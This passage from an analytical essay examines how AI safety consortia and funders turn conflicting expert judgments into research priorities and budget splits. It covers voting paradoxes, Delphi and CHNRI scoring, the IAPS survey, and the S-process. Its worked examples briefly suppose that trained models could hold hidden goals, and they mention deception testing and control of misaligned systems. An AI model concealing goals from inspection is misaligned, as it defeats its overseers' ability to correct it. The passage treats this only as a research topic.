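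Bengio, Clare and colleagues avoid arguments in the report by narrowing its subject. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. They dropped these to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because other bodies, including a United Nations panel, cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is sensible, but the new edition does not record the dissent of any ethics researcher who thinks bias should come first.

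### Two opposed camps

A smaller group tried to publish its agreements and its reasons together. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very quickly. That month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The five writers named here then joined the security researcher Nicholas Carlini to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

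Carlini wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, and they rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented their views. The project grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Carlini, Larsen and Kapoor spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Five of the statement's eleven points are about how AI will develop, for example that it will be at least as important as the internet. The other six are about what people should do. Both camps want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agree that a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such rapid improvement will happen.

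People can support the same alignment research for different reasons. Everyone agreed that alignment is unsolved and deserves investment, and that developers also need ways to control systems that may be misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor see alignment as helpful but expect other controls to provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems, but considers alignment extremely important for AI that can do virtually everything a top human can, because it expects the other controls to fail at that level.

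The two camps could run a programme together if they had enough money for both kinds of research, but they would probably split if they could fund only one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects the claim that control without alignment is enough, and the idea that people can label some risks "speculative" and then give them lower priority. None of the eleven points resolves this dispute about ranking.

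Sunstein would have expected these authors to keep the peace by leaving some reasons unstated, but they printed their reasons beside many of the shared points and still agreed. They had some advantages over a consortium, with only six people and no budget to divide. They also didn't have to compromise on their forecasts, because the joint statement lists places where the two views already overlap and does not attempt a middle ground. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has discussed why a middle ground is hard to find.

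That overlap may not last. When they signed, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave 2030, 2035 and 2033 as their median dates for AI at the level of top humans. Both sides oppose giving current systems control of critical infrastructure, but the *AI 2027* side might accept it later, after rigorous proof that a system is aligned or adequately controlled. The two sides would then have to argue about what counts as proof, a question they can avoid while both agree that today's systems are not ready.

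The table compares how the three documents handle disagreement.

| | Singapore Consensus | *International AI Safety Report* | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | A committee and a few coordinators, with comments from participants | An independent team under a chair | One person drafts and five others revise |
| Whose agreement the text needs | Broad consensus, with no stated threshold | The writing team's | All six authors' |
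| Where disagreement appears | In warnings on some topics, and in the 2026 conclusion | In descriptions of the range of expert opinion | Beside the shared points, with each camp's reasons |
| What it leaves open | The order of the topics | Which policies to adopt | Long-term forecasts, and what to fund first |

### Is a list without a ranking any use?

The main objection to a document like the Singapore Consensus is that everyone can sign it because it doesn't require them to give anything up. Suppose a consortium has money for two projects, and all its members have endorsed the seven policy areas of 2026. A member worried about pathogens can cite the list in favour of a biology study. Another can cite it in favour of research on loss of control, and a third in favour of child safety. The list supports all three equally, so the members still have to decide which two to fund.

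Dividing the money into seven equal parts would treat the areas as equally important, which probably none of the members believes, and each part might be too small to finish anything. If the members refuse to rank the areas, somebody else will, most likely whoever controls the largest budget. To make the choice themselves, they need a method of voting or scoring.

The objection is right about rankings, but a list can still make a topic respectable. A research manager who wants to study loss of control can show a sceptical ministry that people from rival companies and several governments put the topic on a shared agenda. This matters most for topics that colleagues might otherwise dismiss as science fiction, and much less for cybersecurity, which is already taken seriously.

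Agreeing on an agenda without agreeing on the reasons can also make cooperation across borders easier to defend. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped organise the conference, describe the document as a shared roadmap and a "common language for international collaboration". They are promoting their own project, so this is weak evidence that it works. But the contributor lists show Chinese and Western researchers accepting the same topics while their countries compete over AI. The 2026 contributors included people from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

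Both editions give these rivals a way to choose joint work without agreeing on what matters most. They identify "areas of mutual interest", where sharing research helps everyone and gives away little competitive advantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. Song and colleagues include warnings that a new model poses a global risk among the things rivals can share. They are more cautious about sharing methods for drawing further dangerous capabilities out of a model. By Adan and colleagues' criteria for the institutes' network, this approach helps members see what they can do better together, but not which problem is most urgent.

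The 2026 edition also contains some information that a funder could use to rank priorities. On child safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the science fairly mature and say that the main constraint is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. On dangerous capabilities, they say that better evaluations may be critical within several months. Without deciding whether child abuse or a cyberattack is worse, a funder could reasonably conclude that the next research grant would do more good in evaluations, and that child safety needs standards and enforcement sooner than new detection methods.

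There is very little public evidence that any of these documents has changed funding. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say they hope to inform research funding, but their summary and conclusion name no grant or budget that the 2025 list had changed. The main aims of the joint statement were to influence policymakers and to develop measurements that would show which camp's predictions are coming true.

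Even a close match between the Singapore list and later grants would be weak evidence that the list influenced funders. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda was one of the sources for the 2025 list, so if its Alignment Project funds a topic on that list, the institute may already have wanted to fund it. Better evidence would be a funder that added a topic after the list appeared and cited the list as its reason, or one that moved money away from work the list left out.

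## How are conflicting judgments turned into one ranking?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists research priorities without ranking them, so a consortium with limited resources still has to decide what comes first. Its members could vote, but the group's result can be contradictory even when every member reasons consistently.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three members of a consortium, A, B and C, have to decide whether to fund research that inspects the internals of AI models. They agree that it is worth funding if, and only if, two claims are true:

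- P: training can give models hidden goals.
- Q: inspecting a model's internals can reveal such goals.

| | P | Q | Fund inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's position makes sense. B thinks that models can acquire hidden goals but that nobody will find them by looking inside. C trusts the tools but doubts there are hidden goals to find. Yet a majority accepts each reason for funding the research, and a majority opposes funding it. A and B form the majority for P, while A and C form the majority for Q, so only A accepts both reasons.

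The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts where several judges decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002) argued in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that any group can face it when its decisions depend on reasons, and called it the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that they can afford the loss. But each employee rejects a different claim, so all three vote against the guard.

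The votes can happen at different meetings. A consortium could endorse P in a January report and Q in a June report, then turn down the inspection project in September. Readers of both reports could reasonably ask why.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that this is not a peculiarity of majority voting. They considered rules for combining members' judgments that meet three conditions:

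- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views that members could hold, provided each member is rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's answer to a question depends only on how members answered that question, and the same pattern of answers always produces the same result.

List and Pettit also required the group's judgments to be complete (it answers every question), consistent (it never accepts both a claim and its negation) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts). They proved that no rule can meet all their requirements if the group has at least two members and has to judge P, Q and "P and Q".

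The case of A, B and C shows why. Two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, three claims with equal support must get the same result. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has rejected.

A group therefore has to give something up, and List and Pettit think four of the options are workable. It can give up anonymity and let a chair decide when the votes conflict. It can give up completeness and accept a claim only when a very large majority supports it. For *k* questions, requiring a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* rules out contradictions. With three questions, the majority must be more than two-thirds, so a group of three must be unanimous. A, B and C are not unanimous on any question, so they would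 neither fund the project nor reject it.

They could also talk until their views converge. Majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, the supporters are all on one side and the opponents are all on the other. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. A, B and C can't be lined up this way. Members who differ only in how much they worry about AI might be, but members who disagree about both causes and methods probably couldn't.

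The remaining option is to give up systematicity by voting on some questions and deducing the answers to the rest. Usually the group votes on the reasons, P and Q, and deduces the decision from the results.

### Voting on reasons or on decisions

The members would fund the inspection project if they voted on the reasons, but not if they voted on the decision. To compare the two methods, suppose each of the three members has a 70% chance of being right about P and, independently, a 70% chance of being right about Q.

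| What is true | Chance of funding after a vote on reasons | Chance of funding after a vote on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of them | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Neither | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Under these assumptions, a consortium that votes on reasons funds more of the good projects but also more of the bad ones. A consortium that worries most about missing something important should lean toward voting on reasons, while one that can fund very few projects may prefer to vote on decisions.

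Voting on reasons is easier to manipulate than voting on the decision, at least when members care mainly about what gets funded. B opposes the project, but an honest vote on the reasons would fund it. B can prevent this by pretending to reject P, which then loses two to one. C can do the same with Q. In a vote on the decision, B has no reason to lie, because voting for the project could only make funding more likely.

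Some members may care more about what the consortium says in public. A company might not want the consortium to announce that training can give models hidden goals, so it might vote against P whatever its researchers believe. Voting on the decision avoids this problem because the consortium doesn't have to announce its reasons. But then the researchers whose proposal failed don't learn what evidence would have changed the result.

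Members also have to agree which questions count as reasons. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. A member who is certain that inspection is a waste of money might reason backwards and conclude that either P or Q must be false.

### Delphi, scoring and workshops

Groups that set research priorities usually have dozens of options to compare, so they tend to use scores and rankings more than yes-or-no votes.

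The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, uses anonymous rounds of rating and revision so that experts don't defer to the most senior participant. It has no standard formula for the final result. Organisers often report the median and set their own rule for what counts as consensus.

Saeri and colleagues, who used Delphi to compare AI risks, set a fairly strict rule for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. The experts reached consensus 81% of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable" (5), but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). The rule itself explains part of this difference. A median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose 5, which is already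 close to the required 60%, but a median of 3 can come from answers spread across the whole scale.

Repeated rounds can clear up disagreements that come from misunderstood definitions, but after all three rounds the experts still differed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which remedies would work, so a severe risk would rank high even if no affordable study could reduce it. A consortium therefore could not turn their list of risks directly into a list of research projects.

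The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) has a scoring method for ranking research. According to *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, a panel of 15 experts developed it in 12 meetings between 2005 and 2007, with World Bank funding. A small working group first defines the problem, the population, the time frame, how much risk investors will accept, and the criteria. A larger group of experts then proposes research questions and scores each one on each criterion, such as whether a study could answer the question and whether the answer would reduce disease. A score of 1 means yes, 0 means no and 0.5 means undecided. Experts leave a blank if they don't know enough to judge.

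The organisers calculate two things:

Criterion score = sum of the scores ÷ number of answers received

Priority score = (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *wₙSₙ*) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

Each *S* is a project's score on one criterion, and each *w* is that criterion's weight. *Ideometrics* explains that organisers can also exclude ideas that score below a minimum on a particular criterion.

The weight given to each criterion can decide the ranking. Suppose a benchmark for jailbreaks scores 0.9 for answerability and 0.4 for importance, while a study of hidden goals scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, both projects get 0.65. If importance counts double, the study of hidden goals gets 0.70 and the benchmark gets 0.57. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* describes a planned exercise on lung health in which researchers and clinicians score the questions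 but local stakeholders set the weights. An AI consortium could divide the work similarly, with technical experts judging what a study could achieve and a wider group deciding how much each criterion matters.

The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, relies more on discussion. It brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose research questions about a particular condition. They collect questions through an open survey, remove those that research has already answered, and use a second survey to cut the list to a manageable length. At a final workshop, small mixed groups rank the remaining questions with a neutral facilitator. The organisers add up each question's positions across the groups. Participants then discuss the combined ranking, usually in newly mixed groups, until they agree on a top ten.

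In a workshop, people can ask what a colleague meant and change their minds immediately. But they lose the anonymity of Delphi, which would matter a lot in an AI consortium. A university researcher whose team depends on a company for access to its models might hesitate to argue against that company's favourite project in front of its staff.

### What an average hides

Suppose six experts use CHNRI's scale to score two projects on the same criterion:

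| | Scores | Average | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | Half the experts said yes, half said no |
| Project Y | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | All six were undecided |

Three experts think project X is good and three think it is not, while none of them has made up their mind about project Y. A ranking based on averages puts the two projects level. If the consortium can pay for one cheap pilot study, X is probably the better choice, because a clear result would show half of the experts that they were wrong. If the project needs every member to lend staff, Y may be easier to run because nobody opposes it.

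The organisers could also check who gave which score. If the three who rejected X all fear misuse and the three who supported it all fear misalignment, the split probably reflects their different views about what causes AI risk. More detail about X's budget or timetable would then be unlikely to change their minds.

A margin of error can make this confusion worse. *Ideometrics* describes how CHNRI organisers use bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the existing scores, with repeats allowed, and averaging each one. For X, the middle 95% of those averages runs from 0.17 to 0.83. For Y, every sample averages exactly 0.5, so the interval has no width. Y looks as certain as a result can be, even though all six experts were undecided, because the interval measures only how much the experts disagree with one another.

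### The 2025 survey of research priorities

*Expert Survey*, led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, is the most detailed attempt to rank technical AI safety research. It invited 515 specialists to rate 105 research areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Only 53 took part, and they rated only the areas they felt they knew.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale of 1 to 5. The importance statement was that a solution would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers averaged the ratings for each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. They left out 29 areas that had two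 or fewer ratings on either statement. The table shows the top and bottom of the remaining 76, with the number of raters in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
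| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 74 | Why very large models can generalise well (double descent) | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms tend to favour | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training reaches a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

The broad pattern is more believable than the exact order. Tests and monitoring tools fill most of the top places, and theories of how machine learning works fill the bottom ones. But if one of the three people who rated forecasting 5 for importance had rated it 3, forecasting would have dropped from first place to sixth.

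Some areas had the same average rating but very different levels of agreement. Improving evaluation methods and securing data centres both averaged 4.14 for importance, but the variance, a measure of how far ratings spread around their average, was 0.44 for evaluation methods and 2.14 for data centres. The experts disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. Twelve people rated this area, with a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability. An even split between ratings of 1 and 5 would give a variance of about 4. The experts agreed most about detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities, which sixteen people rated, with neither variance above 0.38.

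Multiplying the averages can also bring back the discursive dilemma. If one expert rates a project 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5, each expert's ratings multiply to 5. But both averages are 3, so the group's score is 9, higher than either expert's. CHNRI's weighted average avoids this as long as nobody leaves a blank, because averaging across experts first or across criteria first gives the same answer. A consortium that prefers to multiply could calculate each expert's product before averaging.

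### A newer ranking for AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used a more complicated formula. They held a workshop where 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each one would take, and two researchers counted the efforts already under way. The final list had 68 projects, with the following formula for each:

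Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula divides the value of solving a problem equally among everyone working on it. If one other serious effort already exists, a new project gets half the score it would get alone. This helps steer money toward neglected problems, but a weak existing effort lowers a new project's score as much as an excellent one would.

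Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted them from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They wanted the numbers to match the wording of their scoring guide, and some problems may be ten times as important as others. But the conversion gives a lot of influence to experts who give a project the top rating. If all 14 experts rate a project 4, it averages 10. If two experts rate another project 5 and the other twelve rate it 2, it averages 14.3 and ranks higher, although its average on the original scale is only 2.4.

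Only two projects appear in both the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective: systems for sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, and an online hub for security resources came first for cost-effectiveness, but neither made the other top ten. Consortium members who wanted either project could therefore cite the same experts in support.

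### Choosing the experts and the criteria

In all these exercises, a few people made decisions before any scoring started. For *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, a CHNRI exercise, a core group of seven set the scope and then asked 348 experts for ideas, of whom 74 replied. In the Afghan exercise described in *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*, a small working group chose the criteria before a larger one proposed and scored questions.

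The choice of experts strongly affected the ranking in the IAPS survey. The ranking omits all areas under fairness, accountability, ethics or privacy because too few people rated them. Of the respondents who described their backgrounds, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science. The experts never compared discrimination with cyberattacks, though a reader who saw only the ranking might think they had judged discrimination less urgent.

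The definition of severe harm would have disadvantaged those areas even with more raters. A hiring tool could unfairly reject thousands of people without killing anyone or causing $10 billion in damage. A member who worries mainly about ordinary failures of deployment would have good reason to object to that threshold before the survey began, since a later objection could look like resentment of the results.

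The tractability question specified a budget of $10 million over two years, which also affected the order. Controlling access to models and making their interfaces harder to attack scored 4.75 for importance, the same as tests for deception, but ranked 44th overall because respondents doubted that this budget would achieve much. The ranking is therefore a poor guide for a consortium with ten years and $200 million. The researchers recognised this problem and published a separate list of important areas that may need longer and larger programmes.

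Experts may also have a stake in the result. Gekker and two of his co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Standards for security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and his co-authors disclosed this connection, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for features of the method that might have favoured the company. The connection doesn't mean the ranking is wrong, but members of a consortium will often score projects they hope to carry out themselves.

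A consortium could limit these problems by agreeing on the criteria and weights before anyone proposes a project, and by excluding members' scores for their own proposals. It could also publish the ranking under several sets of weights. If a project ranks near the top under all of them, members have less reason to argue about which weights are right.

### Do funders follow the rankings?

The AI rankings are too recent to provide much evidence. IAPS cited its survey in its advice on the US government's 2025 plan for AI research and development, which shows that it tried to influence funding, but not that anyone changed a budget. The survey team also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had recently invited proposals on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The call closed in April 2025, a month before the survey was published, so the survey cannot have prompted it.

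Global health has a longer record, with more than 200 published CHNRI exercises, many of them led by national governments, funders and international bodies. Their repeated use of the method suggests they find it helpful, but a funder could run such an exercise and still spend as before. To find out whether the ranking changed a funder's spending, someone would have to compare its grants before and after, preferably alongside those of a similar funder that had not used one.

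In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities from James Lind Alliance partnerships with the treatments that researchers were testing in registered trials. Drugs made up a much larger share of the trials than of the priorities. Some of the trials may have started before the relevant list appeared, so researchers may not have ignored a ranking, but the gap still suggests that they and patients wanted different things. Companies that pay for trials also have a reason to test drugs they can sell, whatever a workshop recommends. AI companies have similar freedom in a consortium such as NIST's, where members contribute expertise and models instead of paying into a common fund. A member that dislikes the ranking can offer less help with the top-ranked projects.

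## How should money be divided among rival approaches?

A ranking shows which projects a consortium's experts prefer, but not how much money each project should get. If the consortium funds projects in ranked order, it could spend everything on one theory, because experts who believe a theory will probably give high scores to every project that relies on it. Philosophers of science have studied when a group does better by also funding work on a theory that is probably wrong.

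### Backing the less likely theory

Philip Kitcher posed the problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He imagined scientists choosing between two methods for discovering the structure of a molecule. If they all choose the method with the better chance of working, the group may do worse than if a few of them tried the other, because the tenth person to join a project usually adds less than the first.

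The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose a consortium has ten units to split between two approaches. Approach A can succeed only if cause A is the true source of the danger, which has a probability of 0.6. Approach B can succeed only if cause B is, which has a probability of 0.4. An approach that addresses the true cause and receives *n* units has a 1 − 0.8ⁿ chance of success, so each extra unit removes a fifth of the remaining chance of failure. If A gets *n* units and B gets the rest:

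Chance of success = 0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

The table gives the result for several splits. Its last column repeats the calculation for a member who is 80% sure of cause A.

| Units to A | Units to B | Chance of success if A is 60% likely | Chance of success if A is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
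| 0 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

At 60% confidence in A, the best split is six units for A and four for B. The tenth unit given to A would add less than 0.02 to the chance of success, while the first unit given to B would add 0.08. Even the member who is 80% sure of A should give B about two units. Giving B nothing makes sense only for someone who is more than 88% sure of A.

Members who disagree strongly about causes may therefore disagree less about how to divide the money. Suppose one member is 80% sure of A and another is 80% sure of B. Each would like to give eight units to their favourite, a division they think has a 0.74 chance of success. An even split has a 0.67 chance whoever is right. Accepting it lowers the chance of success a little in each member's view, but giving all the money to the other's favourite would lower it far more.

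The example assumes that only one cause is real, but misuse and misalignment could both be dangerous, and a group might then need both approaches to work. In that case, an even split has a 0.45 chance of complete success, an eight–two split has a 0.30 chance, and giving everything to one approach has no chance.

### When splitting wastes the money

Some research achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size. Suppose neither approach can work with fewer than eight units, and the formula is the same as before for eight or more. Giving six units to A and four to B would then have no chance of success. Giving all ten to A would have a 0.54 chance, while giving eight to A and two to B would have a 0.50 chance, because B's two units would be wasted.

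A threshold also puts more money in dispute. A member who thinks B is slightly more likely than A would want to move all ten units, not just one or two. Extra money would help a great deal, because with sixteen units the group could give each approach eight and have a 0.83 chance of success, compared with 0.58 if it gave all sixteen to A. A consortium with only ten units could look for another funder, or pay for A now and B out of its next budget.

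Resolution, an alignment research organisation formerly called Sequent, makes this kind of argument for concentrating money. It says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it needs a critical mass of closely collaborating researchers with plenty of computing power. Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, promised it $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing it needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. A consortium would have had to persuade several funders to take the same risk.

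Applicants have a reason to claim that a small grant would be useless. A funder can test the claim by asking what they would do with a quarter of the money. A study of jailbreaks might still produce a smaller set of tests, but a quarter of a secure testing facility would be useless. Funders can also attach conditions, as Coefficient Giving did with its $52 million, part of which it can hold back if the team does not grow as planned.

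### Will researchers spread out on their own?

Kitcher thought that ambition could lead researchers to spread themselves across approaches with less direction from a funder. In this version of the example, the ten units are ten researchers who all want to make the discovery, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to make it. If all ten work on A, each has about a 5% chance of making the discovery, while someone who moved to B would have an 8% chance. Researchers would keep moving until seven were on A and three were on B. The group would then have a 0.67 chance of success, nearly as good as with the best split.

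Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this harsh custom helps divide labour well, because a second discovery of the same thing adds almost nothing for society.

These models assume that researchers know how many people are working on each approach and how likely each approach is to succeed. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in 2011 that real scientists don't know these things. In their simulations, when scientists could see only some of their colleagues, the group often divided its labour badly. AI safety researchers probably have this problem too, since companies keep some of their work secret. A consortium that receives applications from the whole field can see more of the field's work than any one applicant can.

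Kevin Zollman raised a different worry in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). He simulated scientists who share their results and each use whichever of two methods looks better so far. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky early trials can lead them all to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's real example was research on stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in stomach samples, most researchers gave up on the idea of a bacterial cause until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

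In Zollman's simulations, groups found the better method more often when members saw fewer of each other's results, or when they began with stubborn opinions. But when he combined the two, disagreement could last too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example when the group was small and the methods were nearly equally good. Otherwise it mainly slowed the group down.

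Another dispute concerned mavericks, researchers who avoid approaches that others have tried. Weisberg and Muldoon reported in 2009 that mavericks made a group much more productive. In 2015, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors in that argument and showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy. So there is only a weak case for a consortium to recruit contrarians or hide results from its members. The case for splitting money is stronger, because it depends only on diminishing returns and doubt about which theory is true.

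### Letting several judges spend separately

A consortium still needs a way to divide its money when its members disagree about the probabilities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors such as Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a method called the S-process. Several recommenders study the applications. For each organisation, they state how valuable the next dollar would be and how that value falls as the organisation receives more. An algorithm then simulates the grants.

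In this simplified example, two recommenders each have $300,000 to direct in steps of $100,000. The numbers show how much each recommender values the first, second and third step.

| Project | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against jailbreaks | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Detecting hidden goals | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 1 |
| Shared test facility | 5, 4, 3 | 6, 4, 2 |

The recommenders take turns, and each gives the next $100,000 step to the project where they value it most. Recommender 1 gives its first two steps to jailbreak defences, and Recommender 2 gives its first two to detecting hidden goals. For its third step, Recommender 1 chooses the facility, which it values at 5, over jailbreak defences, which it values at 2. Recommender 2 also chooses the facility over a third step for hidden goals, although it now values the facility at 4 because the facility already has $100,000.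 Each project ends up with $200,000, including jailbreak defences, which Recommender 2 considered worthless.

A project can therefore win money with one enthusiastic supporter, even if the other recommenders think it is useless. This protects minority theories, but it also lets one recommender with bad judgment fund a bad project. The recommenders use approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like, to decide what to discuss. When they discuss their evaluations, they can point out each other's mistakes, but they cannot veto a grant. They can change their own numbers until the end of the last meeting.

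The donors also state how much they value deferring to each recommender, and they can adjust this during the process. In one 2023 round, they could also make final changes to the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected that round to distribute $21.29 million, including $9.62 million recommended by another programme, Lightspeed Grants.

Members of an AI safety consortium could use the method without agreeing on causes. A company worried about misuse and a charity worried about misalignment could each trust a different recommender with most of its money. Each would see what the other was funding and could avoid duplicating it. The main temptation would be to understate the value of shared work, such as the test facility, in the hope that somebody else would pay for it.

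### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the good ones. Some funders let reviewers choose the outstanding proposals first and use the lottery only for the rest.

The argument for a lottery is that reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Different reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than scores for different applications. All 25 projects had eventually won funding, so the study suggests that the ranking of good proposals depends heavily on who reads them, but it does not show that reviewers fail to recognise bad ones.

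New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery since 2013 to award its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants, 39% of whom replied, and reported in 2020 that 63% of respondents accepted the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant. Support was higher among people who had won. Most respondents said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may not save researchers much work.

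The British Academy began a trial of partial randomisation for its small research grants in 2022 and later reported applications from a wider range of researchers and institutions. Because the Academy changed the rules for all applicants at once, other changes over the same period could partly explain the wider range. Neither of these trials shows whether projects chosen by lot produce better research.

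A lottery stops reviewers from using small differences in scores to favour their own theory. But it rewards whichever approach attracts the most applicants. If forty acceptable proposals study misuse and ten study misalignment, a draw for ten grants will on average pick eight on misuse and two on misalignment. A consortium that wanted a different split would have to hold a separate draw for each approach.

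### Earmarks and fixed shares

Funders can also avoid a joint decision by each choosing which approach to fund, but this may change the overall split less than it seems to. In the ten-unit example, if one funder reserves three units for B, the others can put six of the remaining seven into A and one into B, which keeps the six–four split. The earmark changes the total for B only if it is larger than the four units B would have received anyway.

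A consortium can instead agree on a fixed share for each theme and have different people judge each theme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a similar arrangement. Six recommenders worked on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. An organisation's total was the sum of the three tracks' recommendations, so the main group could not block money that the fairness group wanted to give.

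The US Human Genome Project set aside 3% to 5% of its yearly budget for research on ethical, legal and social questions, so its biologists did not have to decide each year whether a study of genetic discrimination was better than more sequencing. But fixed shares can outlast the reasons for them. The NIH spent about 10% of its budget on HIV and AIDS for more than two decades, until 2015. A consortium could guard against this by giving each share an end date and requiring members to vote to renew it.

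### The AI Safety Fund

The two largest joint funds backed partly by AI companies mostly use expert panels. The founding members of the FMF (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) launched the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners in October 2023. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), followed in July 2025. The table describes both funds as of late 2026.

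| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Total money | More than $10 million | More than £27 million |
| Latest round | 11 grants worth more than $5 million, from over 100 proposals | 60 grants, from more than 800 applications |
| Size of a grant | $350,000 to $600,000 in the 2024 call | £50,000 to £1 million, occasionally more |
| Length of a project | Up to one year | Four to six months recommended |
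| Topics | Mostly evaluations, biosecurity and cybersecurity | Misalignment, studied through many disciplines |

The AI Safety Fund began with a narrow purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said the fund would mainly support new evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the money with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

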